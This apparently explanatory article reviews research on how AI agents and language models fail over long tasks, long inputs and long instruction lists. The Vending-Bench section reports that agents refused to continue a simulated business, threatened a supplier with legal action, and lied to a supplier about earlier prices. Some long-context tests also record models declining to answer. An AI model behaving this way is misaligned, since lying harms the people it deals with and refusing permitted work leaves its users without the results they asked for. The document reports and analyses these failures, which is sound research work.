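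METR's results for GPT-5 show that tasks of similar length for people can vary widely in how hard they are for the model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would pass six out of six attempts on only one task in 64.

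Two half-lives are not enough to explain this pattern. In the example above, the agent would succeed 25% of the time on two-hour tasks of the harder kind, and it would fail all six attempts on only about 9% of all two-hour tasks. Some tasks must have been almost impossible for GPT-5. So part of the decline in its success curve probably comes from a growing share of tasks that it cannot do, rather than a growing chance of making a mistake on tasks that it can do.

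Mittal's data show the same effect. For the standard version of the tasks, the decline in the pooled odds implies a 90-to-10 ratio of about 1,000, but exponential decay, which has a ratio of 22, fits most of the individual curves best.

Mittal's projections for widely used benchmarks contain an error. Mittal says they come from an average accuracy of 0.61 per step, and gives 42% success at eight steps and 24% at a hundred. But that accuracy would give only about 2% success at eight steps and practically zero at a hundred. The published figures would make more sense as an average of separate projections, raised by a few very reliable pairings of model and task. They are a poor guide to how a typical agent would perform.

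A mixture could also hide hazard rates that rise, or a sharp limit on each task, as in the earlier example of five programming tasks. METR's data also don't rule out a hazard rate that falls within individual tasks, for instance because the hardest part is finding the right approach at the start. To tell these possibilities apart, testers would need to make longer and shorter versions of the same task and report success on each version separately.

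For someone using an agent, how much its success rate varies between tasks can matter more than the average rate. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of two-hour tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its overall success rate is 50%, but after one success on a particular task, the chance of succeeding on it again is 83%, and after one failure it is 17%. Three attempts would produce at least one success on 62.5% of these tasks, compared with 87.5% if every task had a 50% chance of success.

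## What happens inside a single run that goes wrong?

Researchers have to follow individual runs to see how a failure unfolds, because success rates only measure how often agents fail at long tasks. In some runs, one small mistake ends all useful work. In others, the agent corrects a similar mistake, or the work gets slightly worse at every stage.

### A vending machine business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It searched the web for wholesalers, ordered stock by email, and sent a second agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect cash. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula set each day's sales from prices, weather, season and day of the week. Each task was simple, but a run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The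 agent had access to only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could keep notes.

Most models had five runs each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. But only three of its five runs made a profit, and in its worst run it sold nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within a few days without a sale.

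Runs usually went wrong after the agent misunderstood when a delivery would arrive. After an order, the supplier emailed an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to stock the machine. The helper reported an error because the goods didn't arrive until later that day. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting or checking the inventory again.

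In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made this mistake and also misread the rules, taking failure to mean ten days without sales rather than ten days without paying the fee. It announced that the business had closed, treated the continuing $2 charges as theft, and tried to report them to the FBI. After that, it refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent daily legal threats to a supplier whose goods had arrived. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and made no working call in about 1,300 messages.

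These failures sustained themselves. An agent that has decided its business has failed stops checking the inventory, so it doesn't see that the stock has arrived. Its context also fills with its own refusals, which may make further refusals more likely, as in the self-conditioning experiments. Backlund and Petersson did not edit the history to test this.

A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed, and later produced complaints and stories about itself instead of useful work. More than 800 messages after giving up, it noticed that the delivery email had come after its failed attempt to restock. It tried again and made some sales. The stock had been available for much of that time, but the business stayed closed because the agent was mistaken about what had happened.

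### Did the failures begin when the memory filled up?

For nine models, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the agent's memory reached its limit. The correlation was only 0.167, so they conclude that a growing context cannot fully explain why sales stopped.

The low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its memory until day 111. Its average scores are identical to its worst scores, which suggests that they come from a single run. The correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. That doesn't show that full memories cause failures either, since an agent that writes more per simulated day would probably both fill its memory and stop selling earlier.

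The gap between the memory filling up and sales stopping is better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. Once the memory is full, the context stops growing, so growth cannot explain what happens later. Forgetting could explain it, because each new message then pushes out an old one. But when Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini different amounts of memory, it did worse with more memory, which counts against forgetting as the main cause.

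### How newer models manage

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since replaced it with a harder version that lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In the new version, suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of degradation. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515.

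The published standard errors support this. If one of a model's five or six runs had ended with nothing, the standard error would be at least 20% of the model's average. Among the ten best models, the largest is 19%, so none of them seems to have had a run that lost everything. Part of the improvement may come from the test itself, which now gives agents better tools for notes and reminders.

Some recent models still did very badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average balances of $35 for Grok 4.3 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. The problems it describes in the newest models are mainly dishonesty, not confusion. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts.

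An agent can stay organised for a year and still run the business badly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled details of the original paper, suspected that a supplier's closure was a set-up, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. A low final balance can therefore result from excessive caution as well as collapse. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of vending operations, likewise argues that final results reveal little about why agents fail.

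Andon Labs has also had agents run real businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money over that period. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, and sold nothing. The results page for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows 12 sales across all the businesses. Many new businesses lose money in their first three days, so these losses are not evidence that the agents lost track of what they were doing.

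### When the agent's record of the world goes wrong

The failing vending agents were wrong about where their stock was. Song and Cai built three tasks in which they could measure this kind of error at every step: moving objects between rooms and containers, finding a route through rooms with locked doors, and running a chain of tools in which each tool needs the output of earlier ones.

The runs varied in state size and state dependency. State size is the number of things the agent has to track, set at 5, 10, 20 or 40. State dependency, set at 1, 2, 4 or 6, measures how strongly the permitted actions depend on the current state. Each of the 16 combinations had 100 runs of up to 40 steps. At every step, one call to the model chose an action based on a written record of the world, a second updated the record, and a third checked the action but could not change it.

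In the object puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded at size 5 and never at size 20 or 40, so higher dependency reduced its success only at size 10. In the room task, success fell with both size and dependency. In the tool task, higher dependency already reduced success at size 5.

Errors at a steady rate cannot plausibly explain the puzzle result, even though the sizes double from one setting to the next. A hundred successes in a hundred runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 97%, and a hundred failures with a success rate as high as 3%. Exponential decay could lower the rate from 97% to 3% only if the agent's work grew more than a hundredfold while the number of things to track grew fourfold. Even work that grew with the cube of that number would increase only 64-fold.

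Another concern is that Song and Cai chose the puzzle as their main task partly because it had shown a large drop in a pilot. The pilot had ten runs per setting, and they required a drop of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring settings in both models tested. Only the puzzle met all their criteria. Selecting a task this way makes a large drop less surprising and gives little idea of how common such drops are. It does not explain away the largest drop in the main experiment, because that came from increasing size, whereas the pilot varied dependency. Chance results in the pilot also could not turn a gradual decline into a fall from 100 successes to none.

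If larger puzzles need more moves, some runs may have failed because they reached the 40-step limit. But many runs near the boundary contained invalid actions, so the limit is unlikely to be the only cause.

Song and Cai then asked whether the record or the actions failed first. They counted the record as failed once its average accuracy over a window of recent steps fell below half.

| Task | Model | Runs | Record first | Same step | Action first |
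|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object puzzle | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Object puzzle | GPT-4o mini | 67 | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| Rooms and doors | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| Rooms and doors | GPT-4o mini | 61 | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| Chain of tools | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Chain of tools | GPT-4o mini | 73 | 73% | 25% | 2% |

The median lead was two steps in every row. The percentages cover only runs in which both failures occurred, so they exclude any run in which the agent made an invalid move while its record stayed mostly correct. Such a run would count against the claim.

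The lead also suggests that each record failed within a step or two instead of declining gradually. Two steps before Claude Haiku 4.5's first invalid action in the object puzzle, the record was 68% accurate on average. A median lead of two steps means that accuracy had already fallen below 50% by then in at least half the runs. If those records did not recover, the others must have averaged more than 86% accuracy, so some records were mostly wrong while the rest were still mostly right.

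The bad record probably caused the bad actions, because the agent was designed to choose its actions from the record, but the order of events alone does not prove this. Restoring the true state partway through a failing run would test whether the record was the cause. In Serval's ledger experiment, which did something similar, reminders of the true count corrected the model within two steps.

### Single words that sink a solution

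A model's chance of solving a problem can also drop suddenly partway through its written solution. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters, write one solution to each of 230 mathematics problems. They then restarted each solution 64 times from each successive token and counted how often it reached the right answer. They called a token a cliff if the success rate fell there by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error.

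In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to factorise 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a second 7 where the 3 should have been. Before that token the model could still recover, but afterwards most continuations led to a wrong answer.

Of the 1,610 solutions, 358 contained at least one cliff. Ko and colleagues took the wrong ones and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. On school-level problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 60% of the continuations that started before the cliff and 23% of those that started after it. Because these were new attempts, noise in the original search cannot explain the gap.

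About 32% of solutions with a cliff still ended with the right answer. In one such solution, by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another. Neither cliff was the model's arithmetic error itself. The chance of success rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic.

Some of the reported cliffs cannot be real. The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after each token the model might write next, weighted by that token's probability. If the model writes a token with 99% probability, the chance of success can fall by at most about one percentage point. Yet 9% to 48% of cliffs, depending on the model, occurred at tokens with more than 99% probability. Ko and colleagues call these cliffs deterministic, and they must come from sampling noise or a flaw in the restarts. When the true success rate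 is near 50%, noise alone would produce a false cliff at roughly one token in 300, and many solutions are longer than 300 tokens.

Real cliffs can occur only where the model might well have written something else, which is why going back one token can rescue a solution. This undermines the paper's conclusion that larger models' errors come less from unlucky choices and more from near-certain ones. It also fits the paper's finding that training models to avoid deterministic cliffs improved accuracy less than training on the other kinds.

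### Code that gets worse with each change

Software can deteriorate without any single decisive mistake. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 15 models by having them write programs and then extend them as the requirements changed. The 36 problems had three to eight stages each, 196 in all. In one problem, the agent had to write a tool for searching Python files, then add support for other languages, searches by code structure, and automatic fixes. At each stage, the agent saw the new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

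Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions with more than 10 independent paths through them. They calculate a function's complexity as its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion therefore rises when an agent keeps adding cases to one large function instead of dividing the work among smaller ones.

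Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as the agent added near-identical branches for each new option. Across all attempts, erosion increased by an average of 0.026 per stage on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.12 over a typical problem.

A program's score can jump after a tiny change, and the jump may not show up in the average. This happens because all of a function's complexity starts to count as eroded when it goes from 10 paths to 11. The gradual decline is clearer in the code itself, where each new branch makes the function only slightly harder to work with.

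Human programmers' code decays too, but apparently less. Average erosion was 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects, compared with 0.68 in the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the open-source projects. The study also reports that erosion grew five times faster in the agents' code, but that comparison is shaky because each stage of the agents' work adds a whole feature to a young program, while the human figures come from sampled changes to projects of every size and age.

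No agent passed every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of stages. A stage counted as passed only if the program also passed the tests from all earlier stages, so an early bug could make every later stage fail until the agent fixed it. When only each stage's new tests counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages. Across models, the share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Messier code may be partly responsible, but later stages may also be harder. Giving agents the same change to make in clean code and in eroded code would separate these two explanations.

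Asking for better code improved it from the start but mostly did not stop it from getting worse. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages the model passed also fell, to 9.2%. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first stage and the last.

### Which errors spread, and which get repaired?

Even a low rate of repair makes a large difference over a long run. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing a serious error. If the agent never repairs errors, only 13% of runs are still sound after 200 steps. If an agent with an error has a 10% chance of repairing it at each step, the share of sound runs levels off at about 91%.

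Errors spread most easily when an agent treats its own earlier output as fact. A wrong entry in Song and Cai's record can distort every later choice that uses it. A model has more chances to fix an error in a math problem because it can still see the original question and redo a calculation, as Qwen3-4B did.

An agent can fail even with the right information available if it stops looking for it. The vending agents could check their inventory at any time, but those that had declared the business dead no longer had a reason to. A rule that made them check it every morning might have ended many of the failures within a day.

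Structural decay in code goes unrepaired for another reason. A bug can make a test fail, so the agent can see that something is wrong, but a function that grows by ten lines still works. Restarting the agent would not help. A fresh conversation can remove a false belief, provided the agent's notes don't repeat it, but Orlanski and colleagues' agents began every stage with a fresh conversation and still inherited the code from the stage before. To reverse the decay, an agent would have to spend time reorganising a program that already works, which would not improve its test results.

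## Does a longer input cause a cliff or a slope?

Agents accumulate text as they work, and people paste whole books and code repositories into chatbots. A model cannot read anything beyond the end of its context window, so that limit is abrupt. Accuracy also usually falls as the input grows within the window, a decline often called context rot. Researchers disagree about whether this decline is smooth or has a breaking point.

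### The end of the window

If an input is too long, a system can refuse, cut or summarise it. Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that outsiders cannot reproduce some of the long-input results through its public interface, because the problems exceed the interface's one-million-token limit.

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), a test of agents that work with large amounts of data, shortened long inputs by keeping only the most recent tokens. An agent that loses earlier results this way has to fetch them again.

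Cutting off the start of a long input produces a cliff for each fact but a slope on average. Suppose a system keeps only the last 100,000 tokens, and users ask about facts at random places in a text. The system loses each fact once it falls outside that window. But half the facts remain if the text has 200,000 tokens, and a tenth remain if it has a million. The 90-to-10 ratio, which is the length at which 10% of facts remain divided by the length at which 90% remain, is 9.

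Many agents now avoid a sudden stop by summarising their history before the context window fills, a process called compaction. In one web-search test, Anthropic triggered it at 200,000 tokens and let the model use 10 million in total. Each compaction risks losing a little information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* warns that a summary can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed, so OpenAI's coding agent can also keep notes and search earlier windows.

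### The same question in more text

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on inputs of different lengths. Chroma benefits commercially if models handle long inputs badly, because it sells retrieval software, which finds relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. It also published its code, so others can check the results.

In its main experiments, Chroma hid one sentence in a long text and asked about it, with questions such as "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" It kept the question and the hidden sentence the same while testing eight text lengths and eleven positions for the sentence. Accuracy fell as the text grew.

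The wording of the hidden sentence affected how fast accuracy fell. Chroma wrote eight versions of each sentence and measured how close each version was in meaning to the question. The better models could find even the less similar versions in short texts, but their accuracy on those versions fell faster as the text grew.

Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but don't answer the question, such as advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Distractors lowered accuracy more when the input was longer, and some lowered it more than others. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently.

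Other results were harder to explain. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, even though this made the text incoherent.

In a separate test, models had to copy a repeated word up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence. GPT-4 Turbo did better at about 500 words than at 50 to 250. At around 500 to 750 words, Gemini models began producing words that were not in the input. Claude Opus 4 sometimes remarked on the different word or refused to continue, typically from 2,500 words. At around 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B began producing unrelated text, including repeated statements that it needed a break. These failures look abrupt within a run, but they started at different lengths in different models. Because the output grew along with the input, the test resembles the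 repetitive tasks discussed earlier and doesn't isolate the effect of a long input.

Chroma also asked models 306 questions about past conversations. It tested each model with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Much of the gap for Claude models arose because they declined to answer more often when given the full history. Because the test used only two lengths, it cannot show whether accuracy fell gradually or suddenly between them.

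### Losses when the model can find the facts

A model might do worse on long inputs because it can't find the relevant facts. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule this out. They put the facts at the start of the input, the question at the end, and essays in between. The tasks were adding three numbers from a list, school-level maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs. They report performance losses of 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew.

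In a separate run, the models were asked to recite the facts and the question exactly. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited them correctly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on those questions was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. On many tasks, much of the loss occurred within the first 7,000 tokens.

The recitation test shows that a model can find the facts when told to, but it may not find them while solving the problem. As a proposed remedy, Du and colleagues had Mistral-7B recite the relevant facts and then solve the maths problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

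They also masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. This removed the distraction but kept the facts and the question far apart, and accuracy still fell.

| Model and task | No filler | 3,750 masked tokens | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 97.0% | 86.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama, programs | 57.3% | 51.8% | 35.3% | 40.8% | 7.3% |
| Mistral, sums | 66.0% | 61.0% | 55.0% | 47.0% | 32.0% |
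| Mistral, programs | 34.8% | 27.5% | 26.3% | 24.4% | 26.9% |

These curves have no common shape. Mistral's accuracy on sums follows exponential decay closely, halving about every 29,000 tokens. Llama's accuracy on programs fell much faster at the end, from 40.8% at 15,000 tokens to 7.3% at 30,000. If it had kept losing the same share of its accuracy per token as before, it would have been about 29% at 30,000. Llama dropped this sharply even though 30,000 tokens is under a quarter of its 128,000-token window. The same length nearly fills Mistral's 32,000-token window.

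The evidence for larger models is weaker. Du and colleagues did not measure recitation in the three commercial models because they sometimes refused. With blank space as filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added every set of numbers correctly at 30,000 tokens. Claude's multiple-choice score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers. Claude's published results for sums and programs are also identical at every length, which suggests a copying error.

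### A threshold at 40–50% of the window?

In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) claim to have found a cliff. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 reading questions. The model's context window holds about 131,000 tokens. Its average F1 score fell from about 0.56 on texts that filled 40% of the window to 0.30 on texts that filled half.

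F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. Precision (*P*) is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, and recall (*R*) is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the correct answer is "the lighthouse keeper's daughter" and the model writes "the daughter", precision is 1, recall is ½ and F1 is 0.67. Wang and colleagues gave full marks whenever a response contained the whole correct answer.

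But they removed every response that scored 0 or 1 before looking for the threshold. The threshold is therefore based only on partly correct responses and doesn't reflect how often the model was completely right or completely wrong.

They also never asked the same question at two lengths. Half the questions came from SQuAD, a collection of short passages, and half from NarrativeQA, which uses books and film scripts. The switch between collections cannot directly explain a drop at 40–50%, because NarrativeQA supplied the texts on both sides of the drop. But books tend to be longer than scripts, so the texts beyond the threshold may have differed in kind as well as length.

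Wang and colleagues used five methods to find the threshold, and the results ranged from 41.8% to 45% of the window. This agreement is weak evidence because four of the methods shared the same filtering rules and searched only between 30% and 60%, while the fifth searched only between 35% and 55%. The estimates may also rest on few responses, since the dataset guaranteed only 20 questions in each tenth of the window.

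The drop, if real, may come from how Qwen's developers extended the model's context window. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on texts of up to 32,768 tokens, then used the YaRN method to extend the window to four times that length. The reported drop occurs between about 52,000 and 66,000 tokens, or 1.6 to 2 times the trained length. There is no obvious reason to expect a model trained on longer texts to fail at the same fraction of its window.

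The paper's theoretical prediction doesn't support the general claim. Wang and colleagues calculate that the model's system for encoding positions repeats every 62,832 tokens, or 48% of the window, and treat this as close to the observed threshold. But their formula multiplies that figure by 0.4 to 0.5, which would put the threshold at only 19–24% of the window. They acknowledge that the threshold may be specific to this model.

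### How newer models' scores fall

Results from 2026 do not support the idea that performance generally drops sharply when the input reaches half the context window. In a test called MRCR, a long conversation contains several similar requests, and the model has to retrieve the response to a particular one. The table gives scores on the version with eight similar requests, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and its later announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

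| Input length in tokens | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3% | 98.1% | – | – |
| 8,000–16,000 | 91.4% | 93.0% | – | – |
| 16,000–32,000 | 97.2% | 96.5% | – | – |
| 32,000–64,000 | 90.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
| 64,000–128,000 | 86.0% | 83.1% | – | – |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% | 87.5% | – | – |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
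| 512,000–1 million | 36.6% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.5's score declines gently and slightly unevenly as inputs get longer. GPT-5.4's scores beyond 256,000 tokens are close to exponential decay, which would take them from 79.3% to 63% and then 40%. The drop looks like a cliff because each row covers inputs twice as long as the row before. GPT-6 Astra's score barely declines in the range tested, so any steep fall must lie beyond it. GPT-5.6 Sol has only two data points, which are too few to establish a shape.

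GraphWalks, another common test, fills the input with a network of linked nodes. In the harder version, the model must find all nodes a certain number of links from a starting point. When the input grew from 256,000 to one million tokens, Claude Mythos 5's F1 score fell from 91.1% to 79.4%, GPT-5.5's from 73.7% to 45.4% and GPT-5.4's from 62.5% to 9.4%. GPT-5.4's drop is slightly larger than 47 points, the most that a constant error rate could produce when length quadruples. But as Chroma points out, a longer input contains a larger network, which makes the task itself harder.

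LOCA-bench tested agents at seven input lengths. The agents had to find information in simulated email, calendars and databases. The task instructions stayed the same as the amount of data grew, so the decline in scores cannot come from having more instructions to follow. The next section examines the effect of adding instructions. Each score below covers 75 runs, and the lengths are in thousands of tokens.

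| Model | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 84% | 84% | 65% | 45% | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 71% | 60% | 52% | 44% | 39% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 57% | 40% | 36% | 32% | 21% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 80% | 61% | 45% | 16% | 11% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash decline more slowly than exponential decay predicts. We would expect this from averaging over 15 tasks of unequal difficulty, so individual tasks could still have cliffs. DeepSeek's fall from 45% to 16% is the steepest in the table. Its window is only 130,000 tokens, and the lengths exclude the agent's own reasoning and repeated searches, so some runs may have overflowed it by the time DeepSeek fell to 16%.

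Longer inputs in LOCA-bench also mean more work. An agent that has to list every final exam may have more exams to find, and one omission makes the run fail. For most models, the number of tool calls stopped rising once the data passed 96,000 tokens, even though there was more to search. So some runs failed because the agent didn't search far enough, regardless of how well it could use what it had read.

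The size of the decline varies with the model and the material. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points, and one model lost nothing. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models' results over the same range stayed fairly stable on Java code but were more fragile on COBOL, an older programming language.

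Shortening the history can improve or worsen an agent's results. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of website building over many turns, limiting the context to 10,000 tokens improved Claude Sonnet 4's results. Mittal's agents did worse with a shortened history, which was part of the evidence that the number of steps mattered more than context length. The effect may depend on whether the removed text contained anything the agent still needed.

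### Three explanations and the curves they predict

The first explanation is that a longer input spreads attention over more tokens. A model computes a relevance score for each token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose one relevant token gets as much weight as 10,000 ordinary tokens together. It then gets 91% of the attention among 1,000 ordinary tokens, 50% among 10,000 and 9% among 100,000. This decline is gradual, since the number of ordinary tokens must grow 81-fold for the relevant token's share to fall from 90% to 10%.

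A gradual loss of attention weight can still cause a sudden failure. If the model answers correctly only when the relevant token gets at least half the attention, it will get this question wrong once the text exceeds 10,000 ordinary tokens. It would fail other questions at other lengths, so its average accuracy would decline gradually. Raju and Netrapalli's theory of attention errors similarly combines a gradual cause with a threshold.

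A second explanation is that a longer text is likely to contain more distractors, passages that a model could mistake for the right one. If each distractor has the same small, independent chance of misleading the model, accuracy decays exponentially with their number. Chroma's results with one and four distractors support this explanation. But the harm from a fixed number of distractors also grew with length, so their number cannot be the only cause.

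The third explanation is that some positions were rare or absent in training. Llama, Mistral and Qwen use rotary position embedding, which represents a token's position by rotating parts of its internal representation. Attention then depends on the angle between two tokens, which is set by the distance between them. Some parts rotate quickly and others slowly, like the hands of a clock. Beyond the longest distance in training, the slow parts reach angles the model wasn't trained on, which could cause a cliff near the trained length. YaRN reduces the problem by adjusting the rotation so that longer distances produce more familiar angles. Distances that were rare in training, but not absent, would more plausibly cause a slope, because the model has had some training on them.

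Du and colleagues' masking experiment favours the position explanation. Masked tokens receive no attention and cannot be mistaken for the answer, yet accuracy fell as the distance between the facts and the question grew. Another of their experiments suggests a different cause, so more than one mechanism is probably involved. When they put blank space before the facts and kept the facts next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, possibly because the blank tokens received some of the attention.

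To test whether unfamiliar positions cause a cliff, researchers could train otherwise identical models on texts of different maximum lengths, then give them the same questions with increasing amounts of filler. If the explanation is right, models trained on longer texts should reach the cliff at longer inputs. The number of similar passages would have to stay fixed, and the input lengths would have to be closely spaced around each model's training limit.

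## What happens when a model or its servers are given too much at once?

A prompt that contains more demands than a model can meet lowers the quality of the answer. If a service receives more requests than its machines can process, answers mainly arrive late or not at all, because a busy server doesn't make the model reason any worse. But answers do get worse if the operator handles the demand by switching users to a weaker model.

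### Hundreds of instructions in one prompt

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called IFScale. The model has to write a business report that includes every exact word on a list, and each word counts as one instruction. They tested 20 models on lists of 10 to 500 words, in steps of 10, and ran each model five times at each length. The score is the share of the listed words that appear in the report.

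The paper describes three patterns of decline as a model is given more instructions. In the threshold pattern, performance is nearly perfect up to some number of instructions and then gets worse. In the linear pattern it declines steadily, and in the exponential pattern it drops early and then levels off.

| Model | Reported shape | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | Threshold | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
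| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Threshold | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Linear | 100% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Linear | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Exponential | 98.0% | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Exponential | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Only o3 has a clear threshold in these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's curve looks more like a milder version of the two "linear" ones, which are not very straight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost points almost twice as fast between 100 and 250 words as between 250 and 500.

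The "exponential" label is also doubtful. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 39 words out of 50, 43 out of 100, 42 out of 250 and 43 out of 500. It seems to have had a limit of roughly 40 words, and dividing a fixed number by a growing total gives a curve that falls steeply and then flattens. Jaroslawicz and colleagues interpret the flat part as a floor, but with the same limit the score would drop to about 4% at 1,000 words. The limit may reflect the length of the reports Haiku wrote more than its ability to keep track of instructions. Haiku took 9 to 12 seconds at all five settings in the table, so its reports probably didn't get much longer.

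At medium effort, OpenAI's o4-mini included about 217 words from a list of 250 but only 172 from a list of 500, and its average response time fell from 436 seconds to 29. The reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* similarly wrote less as they approached the point of collapse.

All these scores give partial credit. If o3 had an independent 97.8% chance of including each of 250 words, it would include all of them only 0.4% of the time.

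### Newer models and harder instructions

The limits for this task have since risen about tenfold. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, published in May 2026 by Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, reran the test on newer models. They scored 100% with 500 words, so Arize tried longer lists. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% at that length, though its score dipped at 4,000.

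At very high loads, some runs failed abruptly. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and output a message saying the request was impractical. An average score of 50% at these loads could therefore come from a mixture of nearly complete reports and nearly empty ones.

Other kinds of instruction overload the same models much sooner. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, met every constraint less than half the time when given seven.

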